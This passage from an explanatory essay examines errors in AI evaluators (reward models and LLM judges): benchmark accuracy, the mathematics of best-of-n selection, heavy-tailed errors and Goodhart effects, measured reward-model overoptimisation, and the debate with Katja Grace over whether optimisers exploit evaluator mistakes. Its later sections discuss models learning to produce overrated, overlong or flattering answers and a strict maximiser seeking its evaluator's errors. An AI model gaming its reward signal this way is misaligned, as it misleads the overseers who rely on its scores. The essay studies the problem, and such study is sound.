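| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model | 76.4% | 87.6% |

The reward model beat a judge four times its size by more than 14 points on each set. Small judges still do badly on LLMBar's Adversarial set. In *VERA* (2026), judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 57% to 60% before an updating procedure and 65% to 70% after it, all below GPT-4's 2023 result. The largest models of late 2026 would probably do much better.

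Some apparent mistakes occur because the judge hasn't been given the test's standards. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on RewardBench 2 from 68.3% to 86.8% just by giving it better judging instructions, which the model had written itself using 100 labelled cases from each subject area. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 68.0% to 96.4%, probably because the instructions specified which requests the test's designers thought a model should refuse.

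Other mistakes can be identified without relying on the labels. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the two answers in LLMBar changed 32% of a very small Qwen model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the much stronger MiniMax models' verdicts. If a judge picks a different answer after the swap, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. A judge that changes 14.7% of its verdicts is therefore wrong at least 7.35% of the time, averaged over both orders.

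A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Nandakishore also tested CLM, a judge that scores answers separately. It changed only 0.02% of its verdicts but got 47.5% of JudgeBench right.

### What best-of-n selection selects

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to a prompt, an evaluator scores them, and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. Let V be an answer's true quality and X the evaluator's error, so the score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

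The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. To find how much of that is quality, we can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for this case. With both means at zero, it is

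E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The two variances are equal here, so half of the score is quality and half is error. The evaluator's errors average zero across all answers, but it overrates the winners by an average of 1.77.

| n | Winner's score | True quality | Error | Quality with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
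| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Selection still helps at every n. A higher score always means a better answer on average, even though the score becomes an increasingly misleading measure of quality as n grows.

A modest improvement in the evaluator greatly reduces the overestimate. The evaluator in the table would pick the better of two random answers 75% of the time. If its errors were half as large, it would do so 85% of the time, and the overestimate at n = 100 would fall from 1.77 to 0.56.

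An error that raises every score equally doesn't change which answer wins. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a model judge consistently gave models' financial work higher marks than human experts did. That alone wouldn't affect selection, but the judge's marks also correlated only weakly with the experts', at 0.20, rising to 0.62 with a detailed marking guide. When scores are normally distributed, the square of the correlation is the share of the winner's score that is real. If we treat the experts' marks as the truth, that share would be 4% without the guide and 38% with it.

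### Rare errors and heavy tails

The result changes if errors are rare but large. Suppose an evaluator scores almost every answer correctly but gives one in 1,000 a 10-point bonus, regardless of its quality. It would pick the better of two random answers 99.9% of the time.

| n | Chance that an answer with the bonus wins | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
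| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 1.50 |

Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Quality recovers slightly at 10,000 because about ten of the answers have the bonus and the best of those is chosen.

This recovery doesn't happen when the error is heavy-tailed, because a still larger error can always occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose an answer scores 20. If quality and error are both normal, the most likely explanation is that each is about 10, but if only the error is heavy-tailed, it is more likely an ordinary answer with an error of about 20.

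Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the answers that pass falls back to the average for all answers as the required score rises without limit. If the error's tail is light enough, as with a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit.

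### How far selection can reach

Best-of-n selection can only choose from what the model writes. To measure how far it moves the output, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

where Q(y) is the probability that the original model writes answer y and P(y) is the probability that y comes out of the selection. For best-of-n,

D ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from ranking the model's answers by score. Let v be the share of answers that score lower than a given one. For a random answer, v is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, v has density nvⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is the average of log(nvⁿ⁻¹) over that density, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is exact if no single answer has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is only an upper limit if some answers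 do. For example, a model that always gives the same answer has a divergence of zero for any n.

The limit is 3.6 for n = 100 and only 10.0 for n = 60,000. An answer that the model writes with probability q appears at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so its chance of winning is at most that, which is never more than nq. Best-of-100 selection returns a one-in-a-million answer at most once in 10,000 prompts on average. An evaluator may badly overrate some bizarre text, but best-of-n selection is unlikely to find it unless the model writes it with a probability of around 1/n or more.

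Reinforcement learning can go further because it repeatedly changes the model to make high-scoring answers more common, and each step starts from the already changed model. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the new model's divergence from the original, hoping to keep its answers within the range where the reward model is reliable.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model writes a worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model gives that answer a score of 1,000, while the average score is zero. A new model that writes it once in 100 times, and otherwise behaves the same, has an average score of about 10. Its divergence from the original model is only 0.08, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2 selection, but its answers are no better.

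They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They had two reward models score thousands of random or machine-written texts, and the scores were mostly roughly normally distributed, though the result for random text scored by one model, Starling, was ambiguous. They then altered text piece by piece to find some that Starling would overrate. The best text they found scored about 2.2, against an average of about 0.3, but a language model would almost never write it. A model trained to write it 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points and diverge from the original model by 13.35, as much as best-of-n selection with n = 1.7 million.

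These results are reassuring but cover only two models, both small by current standards. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed. The proof that selection works with light tails also assumes that errors are independent of quality, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues say is probably false in practice.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

In the classic experiment, from 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges, because measuring true quality with people would have been too expensive. They called the model's scores the gold standard and used them to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Finally, they selected answers by a proxy's score and checked the gold scores of those answers.

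With enough selection, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is four times the divergence. If the peak were at n = 1,000, losing the whole gain would take an n of about 50 billion.

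In the normal case, quality always rises with the score, so that case can't explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that selection favours answers unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so it took more selection before quality fell.

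The experiment doesn't include people's own mistakes, such as preferring an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues also warn that a reward model may be a poor stand-in for people when testing another reward model, because the two may share errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" only for the part of the curve where a higher proxy score means lower true quality. By that definition, the normal case involves no overoptimisation, even though half of the winner's score is error.

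In a 2025 study on real tasks, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a model called Tulu. They also used 17 of those reward models to train Tulu by reinforcement learning. Before that training, Tulu scored 54.1% on the tasks in the last column. The two kinds of selection used different sets of tasks, so only results in the same column are comparable.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
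|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reversed preferences | 6.1% | 20.8% | 38.0% |
| Based on Tulu, fair | 49.8% | 48.0% | 60.2% |
| Based on Tulu, good | 68.7% | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Based on Llama, good | 72.9% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with best-of-16 results (0.87) but predicted the results of reinforcement learning poorly. The Llama-based reward model had the highest test score in the table and the best result with 16 answers, but training with it barely improved Tulu. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

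Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to a mismatch between Tulu and the model that the reward model was built from. Part of the reason may be that best-of-n selection keeps answers close to Tulu's usual ones (the divergence for n = 16 is at most 1.8), whereas reinforcement learning may lead to answers that a Llama-based reward model misjudges. The researchers reported the best version from each training run, so the table wouldn't show a decline later in the run.

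### Whether an optimiser will exploit the errors

Evaluator errors also appear in arguments about the risks of advanced AI. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Evaluators misjudge some ordinary inputs.
2. Selecting for high scores favours inputs that the evaluator overrates.
3. An optimiser will therefore exploit the evaluator's errors, even if nothing in it intends to deceive.

The test sets provide strong evidence that evaluators make mistakes, but most of those mistakes are wrong choices between two answers. Selection depends on how often an evaluator gives very high scores to bad answers, as ResNet-50 did with the pictures in ImageNet-O, and on how much it overrates them.

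The second statement follows mathematically if the errors vary between answers and the generator sometimes produces overrated ones. The third also follows if "exploit" means only that the winners are overrated. This requires no intention, since best-of-n selection only sorts numbers. If "exploit" means that the results get worse, the first two statements aren't enough, because usually the winners are overrated and the results still improve. Gao and colleagues showed that results can get worse, using models they considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

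The errors may be too rare to matter when selection is light. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that recent judges were right about 96% to 97% of the time on one grading task, although only about 60% to 70% of the time on its ambiguous items. If a model writes badly overrated answers once in a million times, best-of-16 selection will return one at most 16 times in a million. But rarity is a poor defence against heavy optimisation, as the evaluator with 99.9% accuracy shows.

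The errors may also shrink as evaluators improve. Gao and colleagues' larger proxies withstood more selection, and the stronger judges on LLMBar changed fewer verdicts when the order of the two responses was swapped. The model being optimised will usually improve too, which might cancel the benefit. It didn't in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a policy with six billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though they compared only those two sizes.

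Katja Grace (2022) argues that the errors may be mild. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. According to *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, she thinks that small differences between an AI's values and people's may not be catastrophic, and that AI may learn human values well enough. She compares learning values to learning human faces, which AI systems have done without leaving out essential parts such as the nose.

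Critics object that an image generator produces typical faces, while an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. The picture that a face detector rates most face-like may not look like a face. Best-of-n selection falls between ordinary generation and full optimisation, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. Both sides could therefore be right about different amounts of optimisation. The critics also point out that people judge faces almost perfectly but are less reliable on complicated plans. People might approve a harmful plan, and an evaluator trained on their approval would learn to score it highly.

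A related dispute is about how hard future systems will optimise. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that an AI that rapidly rewrites itself would probably become a strict maximiser. If many AI systems develop gradually in an economy that values trust and reliability, there may be less pressure to become one. Training on an evaluator's scores may also produce a model that has the habits that scored well but doesn't seek high scores. Such a model would have no reason to look for the evaluator's remaining errors.

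In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that stating the original argument slightly differently avoids them. They think current methods of aligning AI with human values are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

When ResNet-50 misclassifies a dragonfly as a banana, the harm depends on how someone uses the answer, and usually nobody uses it. A reward model's mistake can do more damage, because training can turn one overrated answer into a habit that a model repeats in millions of conversations. Even then, the result may be no worse than answers that are too long or too flattering. An argument that such mistakes could lead to catastrophe needs further premises about how much power AI systems will have and whether people will be able to correct them, and test sets for evaluators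 can't show whether those premises are true.
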